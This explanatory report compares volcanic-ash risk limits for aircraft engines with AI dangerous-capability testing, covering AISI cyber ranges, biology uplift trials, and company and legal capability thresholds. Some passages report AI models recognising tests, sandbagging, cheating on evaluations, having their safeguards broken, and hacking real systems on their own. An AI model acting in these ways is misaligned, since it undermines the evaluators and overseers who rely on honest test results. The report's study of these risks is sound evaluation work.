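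An airline that plans by dose may have more routes to choose from. Clarkson gives an invented example with three flight plans through the same cloud. The first spends 79 minutes in ash of up to 2 milligrams, for a dose of 9.48, and the second spends 35 minutes in it, for a dose of 4.20. The third crosses a denser part of the cloud, with 7 minutes at 4 milligrams and 23 at 2, for a dose of 4.44. A simple limit of 2 milligrams would allow the first route and forbid the third, although the third gives the engine less than half as much ash. Unlike the first, the third also leaves enough of the allowance for the flight home.

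An engine can use up the allowance over several flights. When it may have reached 14.4, the airline has to inspect it. If the engine is in good condition, the count starts again. If not, the airline can set a lower allowance, start cleaning and monitoring the engine, or remove it for repair. Clarkson stresses that an engine won't fail as soon as it passes 14.4. Rolls-Royce says larger doses may also be safe, but it doesn't have the data to set a maximum.

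These figures refer to the ash that actually enters the engine, which can differ from the forecast concentration. Few airliners can measure ash, so Clarkson advises airlines to assume the highest value in each forecast band, which is 2 milligrams between the 0.2 and 2 contours and 4 milligrams between the 2 and 4 contours. This usually greatly overstates the dose, because much of the airspace inside the contours may contain no ash.

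Clarkson has also tried to turn the tolerance limit into a probability. He imagines an aircraft that spends an hour at cruising height in nearly 4 milligrams of an especially harmful ash, then descends, and has to abandon its landing and climb away on two worn engines. Multiplying pessimistic probabilities for each circumstance gives about one in a billion for each time someone considers flying into an ash cloud in line with Rolls-Royce's guidance. The result depends heavily on his estimate that the concentration has at most a 1.2% chance of staying near 4 milligrams for most of the hour. It also covers only this scenario. Clarkson lists as a separate question how likely an aircraft is to meet more than 4 milligrams when its crew was aiming to stay below 2, which is important because forecast errors are large.

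### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The new forecasts are meant to let airlines use these engine figures. In *ICAO Introduces New and Improved QVA Volcanic Ash Forecast* (Bailey, 2026), Matthew Hort of the Met Office says that operators can now "use certified engine susceptibility for flight-route planning". London and Toulouse began issuing the forecasts officially on the same day in November 2025. Toulouse had produced some a few days earlier, when the Ethiopian volcano Hayli Gubbi erupted.

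According to ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026), the other seven centres "should" provide the forecasts from 26 November 2026. The Met Office describes this as a requirement, but ICAO doesn't expect to make it a binding standard until late 2030. For now the service covers only significant ash clouds, and a centre may withhold a forecast if its model can't reproduce how the ash is moving. The centres also continue to issue the traditional advisories.

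ICAO's weather panel agreed the new bands with the aerospace manufacturers' international association. Low is still 0.2 to 2 milligrams, but medium is now 2 to 5, high is 5 to 10, and anything above 10 is very high. ICAO gives no derivation for the 5 or the 10.

Britain has kept the older scheme for deciding who may fly. The CAA requires a risk assessment from any British airline that wants to fly in forecast ash, and an accepted safety case as well above 2 milligrams. From 4 milligrams upwards, airlines with a safety case may fly only if they are satisfied that no high-density ash is actually present. Since June 2015, EASA has also recommended a risk assessment for any level of forecast ash. Before then, it recommended one only for medium and high contamination.

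As a result, 4.5 milligrams is "medium" on an ICAO chart and "high" under the British rules, and lies outside the range Rolls-Royce covers. An airline can work out where ash is expected to exceed 4 milligrams, because the forecasts include an expected concentration at every grid point. But the centres don't publish the probability that ash will exceed that level.

The Met Office estimates that with the new forecasts, a repeat of the 2010 eruption would cause half the disruption of April 2010. That would still mean around 50,000 cancelled flights.

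## What does a dangerous-capability test show about danger outside the test?

A dangerous-capability test shows what an AI model can do under conditions the testers set. It is good evidence of the model's ability but much weaker evidence of how much harm would follow if people could use the model freely. The testers choose a task, give the model tools and a budget, try to draw out its best effort and score the result. Someone then has to infer what an attacker could do with the same model against a real target. Each of these steps can make the model look more or less dangerous than it is, and the errors may not cancel out.

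Most of the cyber evidence in 2026 came from simulated networks. In biology, researchers have also tested novices in a real laboratory, some with AI and some without. AI seems to have helped them much less with laboratory work than it helps people solve problems at a computer.

### The cyber ranges of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before and after their release. One of its cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI built in a route for attackers. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. Over ten attempts it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

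OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news, but 3 of 10 according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Yellow also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, in a retest, became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The simulated network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run,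 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Range | Planted route? | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Yes | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No | None |
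| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

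Ten attempts are too few to rank the models on The Last Ones. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would score 3 or less out of 10 in about a quarter of such tests, and 6 or more in another quarter. So the counts alone don't show that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the first, or that either was better than GPT-5.5.

The Zero Energy result is much less likely to be luck. Reversing the calculation used for the airlines' test flights shows that a model with a success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. But the model attacked the same network every time, so, like KLM's test flights from Düsseldorf to Amsterdam, the runs are weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

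### Choosing the task

A task that is easier than a real attack makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones was easier in at least two ways, because its defences were weak and AISI had built in an entry point. Zero Energy was closer to a careful company's network but still lacked some normal protection. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the systems lacked the latest security updates.

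Other differences from a real company could make the test harder or easier than a real attack. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or leftovers from old IT projects. An attacker therefore has fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI considers the range significantly harder than The Last Ones, but can't quantify the difference.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by using real software. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security company Irregular, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on its work with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device.

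Those flaws exist whether or not anyone runs a test, so they come closer to observed evidence than anything that happens in a range. But Irregular had changed some of the targets. In the browser test, it had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage when an attack gets into one part of the browser. With ordinary settings, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

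Irregular also grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three levels below Elite. So except at the Elite level, the experts' predictions of difficulty were a poor guide to how well the models did. This matters for any threshold that refers to "hard" or "hardened" targets, because someone has to decide which targets qualify.

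The two sets of tests point to different conclusions about hardened targets. AISI says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, which depends partly on attacks against such targets. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both can be right, because a network that follows good practice may still be much less secure than the best-protected systems in the world.

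Test tasks also become outdated. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of problems built from software flaws. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws from its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the 100% score overstates how well the model does against new flaws. The original test will also understate any improvement in later models, because they can't score above 100%.

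### Tools, time and money

If testers give a model poor tools or too little computing time, they will underestimate what it can do. Testers usually cap how much computing a model can use on each attempt. AISI found that raising the caps changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast AI appears to be improving.

The times on Zero Energy show roughly how large this error can be. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so at least half its runs would have failed if AISI had stopped each one after 15 hours. A 40-hour limit would have cut off at least 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs. With a one-day limit, AISI would have reported that GPT-6 Astra usually fails, when it always succeeds if it has enough time.

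A model's failure in a test needs especially careful interpretation for the same reason. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time, more computing or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Attackers don't have to keep to the testers' limits, and a criminal group hoping for a large ransom can spend far more than $168 on each victim.

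Better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work, could also improve a model's results after the test, even if the model itself didn't change. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do.

### Getting the model's best effort

Weak prompting makes a model look safer than it is, and testers can never be sure that another team wouldn't have written better instructions.

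A model might also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can work out who is running its computer can probably also work out that it is being tested, though the experiment doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour.

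A model that recognises a test might refuse to attack or deliberately do worse than it can, which is known as sandbagging. The testers would then underestimate the danger. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A model might instead treat the network as a practice target and attack it more readily than it would attack a real company. Its ability would be genuine, but the testers would overestimate how often it would cooperate with a criminal.

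Testers also switch off safeguards. This is the right way to measure a capability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. But anyone who uses the score to judge the public version will overestimate its danger. AISI warns in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and with extra checks on people who want fuller access.

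The size of the overestimate depends on how well the safeguards hold. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that breaks the safeguards of even the best-defended AI systems. If attackers can do the same, or can steal a model and remove its safeguards, they would get results close to those of a test run with safeguards off.

### Scoring the attempt

AISI counts an attempt on a range as a success only if the model completes the whole attack. On that measure Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on The Last Ones, although it got halfway on average. A regulator who saw only that score would have had little warning that the next model would finish. The number of steps completed is a more sensitive measure, but steps vary in difficulty, and a model can stall at one of them for a long time.

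A model that stops halfway may also be useful to an attacker who can do the rest. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A score for a model working alone does not measure this uplift and probably understates what a skilled person could achieve with the model.

Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model that found a file where the testers had left the answer would get full marks without carrying out the attack. Testers can catch this by reading the record of what the model did, but that is slow for runs that last 15 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

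### From a score to an attacker

The largest difference between Zero Energy and a real company is that the range had automated protection but no security team to notice the intruder and shut it out. A model that works on a network for 15 hours gives a watchful team plenty of time to react. The test therefore can't show whether the Astra models could have stayed hidden or done any damage.

Irregular's results give some reason to think that staying hidden would be difficult. In its smaller tests of evasion, the ability to avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in the other two groups of smaller tests, which cover simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws. So it is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but hardly better at avoiding detection. AISI's range tests whether a model can break in, but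 not whether it can avoid detection.

A setup error also gave the Astra models an advantage from the start, because they could reach internal systems that should have been closed to them. They still had no passwords, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. Real attackers often get a foothold, for example by tricking an employee, so the result is still relevant to real attacks, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to get in from outside. For the next version of the range, AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

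With all these advantages removed, the success rate against a real company might be much lower than 100%. But a low success rate can still mean serious danger if attempts are cheap. Suppose defenders stop 95 of every 100 attacks (an invented figure). An attacker who pays $168 per attempt would spend $16,800 to attack 100 companies and would break into five, at a cost of $3,360 per break-in. If defenders stop 999 of every 1,000, each break-in would cost $168,000, and many attackers would look for another way to make money. We don't know which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured how often defenders would stop such a model.

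Forecasts of ash concentration in 2010 were only as good as the estimates of the eruption behind them. An estimate of danger from a range score likewise depends on what share of real networks resemble the range, how often defenders catch the intruder, and how many attackers can get past the safeguards. Met Office scientists could tune their forecast against measurements of the ash within days, but testers have no such measurements for tuning a range score.

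DSIT, the British government department that AISI belongs to, acknowledged part of this problem in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), which it published with the NCSC. The text describes a project to try out frontier AI in defending the government's own systems. One reason it gives for the project is that "evaluation in synthetic environments gives a limited understanding". The project should provide better evidence about defence, but it can't directly measure how well the same models would do for an attacker.

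### Novices in the laboratory

Testers can measure uplift by giving some people an AI model, denying it to others and comparing how well they do. This removes a lot of guesswork, because the result includes the problems people have when they try to use the model. Researchers have run such comparisons in biology, with tasks done at a computer and in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had only the internet, and the novices with LLMs did better than the experts on three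 of them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a similar comparison with real laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use LLMs or to rely on the internet. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, but the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their plan before the participants began.

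In the trial, 5.2% of the novices with LLMs (about four people) completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five).

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. A standard calculation from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 9 percentage points worse with LLMs to about 6 points better. At the upper end, LLMs would nearly double the share of novices who finish. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 LLMs could not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

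Results on the individual tasks suggest that LLMs helped somewhat. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1 and is therefore compatible with no effect.

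| | Problems at a computer | Work in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What the ratio compares | Accuracy | Chance of success on a typical task |
| LLM group relative to internet group | 4.16 | 1.4 |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The two ratios measure different things and come from different people and tasks, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. Still, an estimate of laboratory uplift from the computer-based results would probably have been too high. The likely reason is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, and both are hard to learn from a chatbot.

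Some of the gap may come from novices not getting the best out of the models. Zhang found that LLMs working alone often did better than novices who were using them. The score of a model working alone therefore overstates what a beginner will manage with it, and a practised attacker could do more than a trial with beginners shows.

The laboratory trial could also overstate the danger, because the organisers supplied the laboratory. An attacker would have to find one without attracting attention, so a real novice would probably finish even less often. But the trial could understate the danger too, because it tested the LLMs of mid-2025. Its results came out in February 2026, and companies have released much stronger models since. Trials like this take months to run and publish, so the models they test will always be out of date by the time the results appear.

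The laboratory trial's closest equivalent in the ash case is a flight by the German Falcon, which measured real ash but only along its own route. The trial measured what people did with AI in the laboratory, but only for one set of tasks, one kind of user and one generation of models. It would be as unwise to treat the trial as a general finding about AI and biological weapons as to judge all of Europe's airspace from one Falcon flight.

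### Which links anyone has checked against events

Webster and colleagues could calculate a typical forecast error for volcanic ash because they had measurements to compare with the model. Nobody seems to have a comparable record of AI models' test scores and the same models' success in real attacks, so nobody can give a typical error for a range score.

The best-checked link is between finding flaws in a test and finding them in real software. The flaws GPT-6 Astra found were in products that people use, and Irregular is reporting them to the companies and projects responsible. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) gives evidence on a much larger scale. In it, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and he credits AI with finding and fixing them faster than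 ever.

There is some evidence that models can also break into real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI system had hacked another company on its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords. These cases are weak evidence about whether models could break into well-defended networks.

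The link from capability to the number of attacks is harder to check, because the evidence changed within weeks. On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts had still not seen the number of flaws exploited by attackers rise to match the growing number found. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

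The two statements don't contradict each other, because the November one concerns AI-assisted attacks in general and the earlier one concerned newly found flaws. But together they suggest that attacks can rise for weeks before the authorities can report the increase. A regulator who took the lack of attacks in September as proof that the tests exaggerated the danger would have drawn that conclusion too early.

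The rise doesn't confirm the Zero Energy result either. According to the NCSC, the attackers used existing hacking software together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI had made ordinary attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Neither the tests nor the attacks of 2026 have shown whether a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would help criminals break into a company with good defences and people watching the network.

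In biology, the laboratory trial tested how far help with written problems carries over to practical work. Researchers would still need to know whether someone who can complete such tasks could go on to make and use a weapon, and only attempted attacks could show this.

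## How are AI capability thresholds set, and what do developers do when tests are inconclusive?

Most AI companies set a threshold by describing a worrying ability in words, then decide whether a model has it, partly from tests and partly by judgement. The alternative is to start from an acceptable amount of harm and work out which abilities would cause more than that, but most of the numbers needed are still guesses. When tests have been inconclusive, Anthropic and OpenAI have treated the threshold as crossed but still released the model, with added safeguards.

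### Two routes to a threshold

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading AI companies promised to say when the risk from a model would become intolerable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a later count of twelve companies' safety policies. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

Capability thresholds are mostly short descriptions. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected the ones for hacking and found them only weakly connected to evidence. One of the more exact comes from Magic, a company that builds coding models, and includes a tenfold fall in what it costs a malicious expert to find new security holes. The policy's wording doesn't explain why a tenfold fall is intolerable and a fivefold fall isn't.

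In 2024 Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving capability thresholds from a limit on expected harm. A company or government first decides how much expected harm it will accept. Analysts then model how the harm would come about, and use the model to find the capability that would push expected harm over the limit.

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million (all invented figures). The expected harm is:

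1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million a year

If a government is willing to accept another $100 million, and AI changes only the success rate, the rate can rise to 2%. The capability threshold is then the test score that corresponds to a 2% success rate in real attacks. Finding that score is hard because nobody has a record that links test scores to real attacks.

Koessler and colleagues wanted such calculations to help companies choose capability thresholds rather than to decide releases directly. That seems sensible while the inputs are so poor.

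### Deriving a threshold for hacking

Anterola and colleagues made the most detailed recent attempt. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, which lets any customer's software use the model. It is lower if the company vets its customers, and can be higher if anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards.

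| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | $500 billion (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Estimate from victim surveys and security spending |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range | 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview | Counted in tests |
| Split of the yearly cost among ten kinds of attack | Chosen to add up to $500 billion | Guess |
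| Extra attempts and successes due to AI | Set separately for each kind of attack | Mostly guesses |
| Harm per success | The same with and without AI | Assumption |
| Effect of restricting access | A factor for each type of release | Guess |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | Zero | Assumption |

Only the range results are direct measurements, and they are simulated evidence. The authors are open about this, and call their parameter values illustrative.

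For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, offered through a public API, the calculation gives $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. The benchmark is $1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risks. To bring the harm below that, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what a public API gives them.

The $67.9 billion could be badly wrong without changing the verdict on public access. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the extra harm falls to $13.6 billion, which is still well above the benchmark. With the central estimate of the cost, the guesses about AI's effect would have to be 68 times too high to reverse the result. (That isn't unthinkable, since the errors in the 2010 ash model could multiply to more than that.)

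The choice of benchmark is a weaker point. California's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. About 73% of that total comes from a very large number of small crimes (phishing, email fraud and common malware). Defenders also use AI against these crimes, but the model leaves this out. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge both problems but point out that the other kinds of attack still add up to about $18 billion.

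The lowest threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose is any success rate on The Last Ones that testers can distinguish from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. They chose it because no model had completed the range before 2026, rather than deriving it from the dollar figures, and they say it would stand even if the harm estimates changed. Like the 0.2-milligram ash contour, it marks the lowest level that can be detected, which is not necessarily dangerous.

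The rule also has a statistical flaw. To stop a single lucky run from deciding the matter, it requires the lower end of a confidence interval (of the type called Clopper–Pearson) to be above zero. But for this type of interval, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is:

1 − 0.975^(1/10) = 0.0025, or 0.25%

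So one lucky run is still enough. Testers could prevent this by requiring the lower end to exceed some positive rate, such as 2%, but someone would have to justify that figure. Anterola and colleagues chose a yes-or-no rule partly to avoid that argument.

Whether a model crosses this threshold also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100, so a company that wanted to stay below the threshold would prefer the shorter test.

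The proposal includes higher thresholds that cover finding security holes without human help and breaking into hardened targets. These thresholds matter more now that several models have completed The Last Ones.

For biology, the same authors concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply together the chances of success at each stage. If every stage had a 50% chance (an invented figure), the whole attack would have a 1.6% chance. If an AI model made the planning stage certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, to 3.1%, because the laboratory work would be as hard as before. But most tests measure knowledge, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the later stages, such as formulating and delivering the agent.

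### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to keep the uncertainty visible and update the answer as evidence arrives. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities, such as a model's ability, the number of attackers and the strength of defences. The probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that lead into it. When analysts learn the value of one quantity, they can recalculate the probabilities of the others.

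A network with just two quantities shows how this works. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a new model can break into well-defended companies. A model with that ability would complete a certain cyber range 90% of the time, and one without it would still do so 30% of the time, because the range is easier than a real company. (These are all invented figures.) If the model completes the range, the chance that it has the ability becomes:

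(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 25%

The result should make the analysts more worried, but it is far from proof. Completing a harder range, which weak models almost never do, would raise their estimate much more. A threshold could then be a probability of serious harm, and each test result would be weighted by how informative the test is.

Jackson and colleagues work through one example, phishing that uses AI, and also consider how AI helps defenders. Phishing is a good place to start because it is common enough for analysts to learn from real incidents. There is far less data on the rarer, more serious attacks that most worry the companies. A network for those attacks would contain many of the same guesses as the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, though it would at least show how much the answer depends on each guess. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a threshold.

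### What the companies' frameworks say

Each of the three leading American developers publishes a framework that sets out its thresholds. The versions below are the ones Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Company and version | Hacking | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | *High*: removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. *Critical*: works out new attacks on hardened systems without human direction | *High*: gives a novice meaningful help to make a known threat. *Critical*: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work without people |
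| Anthropic, February and April 2026 | No threshold | *Lower*: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons. *Upper*: significantly helps expert-backed teams cause far more damage than COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |

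OpenAI's hacking thresholds are capability thresholds, while Google DeepMind's is closer to a risk threshold. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold if good defences or a shortage of attackers limited the harm.

The required responses also differ. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

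OpenAI can lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that this and related changes split safety experts, some of whom praised the company for publishing the update at all. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that "sufficiently minimize" is almost meaningless, because it would be the right standard for any dangerous capability at any level. The objection is fair, since a rule telling airlines to keep ash exposure "sufficiently low" would also fail to specify a limit.

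Anthropic's framework calls for a developer to make a "compelling argument" that a model does not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. It doesn't specify in advance which test results would settle the question. Google DeepMind says it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds.

A company can restrict a model without having set a threshold. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High level for hacking, and OpenAI released it with safeguards and a trusted access programme for security work. Anthropic had no hacking threshold, yet it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Anterola and colleagues use the two cases to argue for a common threshold. But the company without a threshold took the more restrictive action, so the cases are better evidence that outsiders can't predict a company's response than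 that thresholds make companies more careful.

Testers still have to turn a company's wording into pass marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI did this for biology. On one set of questions about problems in virology experiments, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, roughly the score that one expert in five would beat. Astra scored 55.8%. For the Critical level, OpenAI uses tasks such as predicting how small changes to a protein affect what it does. It based three of the four pass marks partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges for each that setting it "is difficult".

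On the protein task, the pass mark is 0.60, where 1 would be perfect prediction, and Astra's best score was 0.40. The pass mark is less exact than it looks, because nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.60 could help an expert make a new pathogen, or that one scoring 0.40 couldn't. The engine makers' figure of 2 milligrams also came mostly from judgement, but at least everyone agreed that ash concentration affects engines.

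### What the law requires

AI rules in the European Union, California and New York mostly require large developers to write their own capability thresholds and follow them. None sets a numerical limit on what an AI model may be able to do.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached, or set other suitable criteria for accepting risk. It must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce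 them a year later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, which thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't require a safety margin. Anterola and colleagues point out that a developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework, but not for having a weak one.

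New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophe. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the European and the Californian rules. Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* dates it to 28 May 2026. The framework's top tier for hacking uses the same words as the Critical level. The framework applies the safety margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold if OpenAI can't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

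An ash regulator can create a margin by setting the limit at 2 milligrams when danger is thought to begin much higher. OpenAI can't lower its threshold by a known amount in the same way, because "reasonably hardened targets" isn't a point on a scale. It can only decide what to assume when it is in doubt. How cautious it is then depends on how much evidence it requires before it considers the matter settled, and its framework leaves this to "a holistic judgment".

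Rules that a company writes for itself can also be hard to enforce. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, and that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in penalties. The dispute was over safeguards against a model acting on its own, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists for models rated High in hacking. OpenAI read the requirement as applying only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The framework mentions that ability nearby, in its description of the risk, so both readings are possible. A regulator would have to settle what OpenAI meant before considering whether the model was dangerous.

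### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under protections it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which it had never used before. It had not established that the model needed them, but it said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon.

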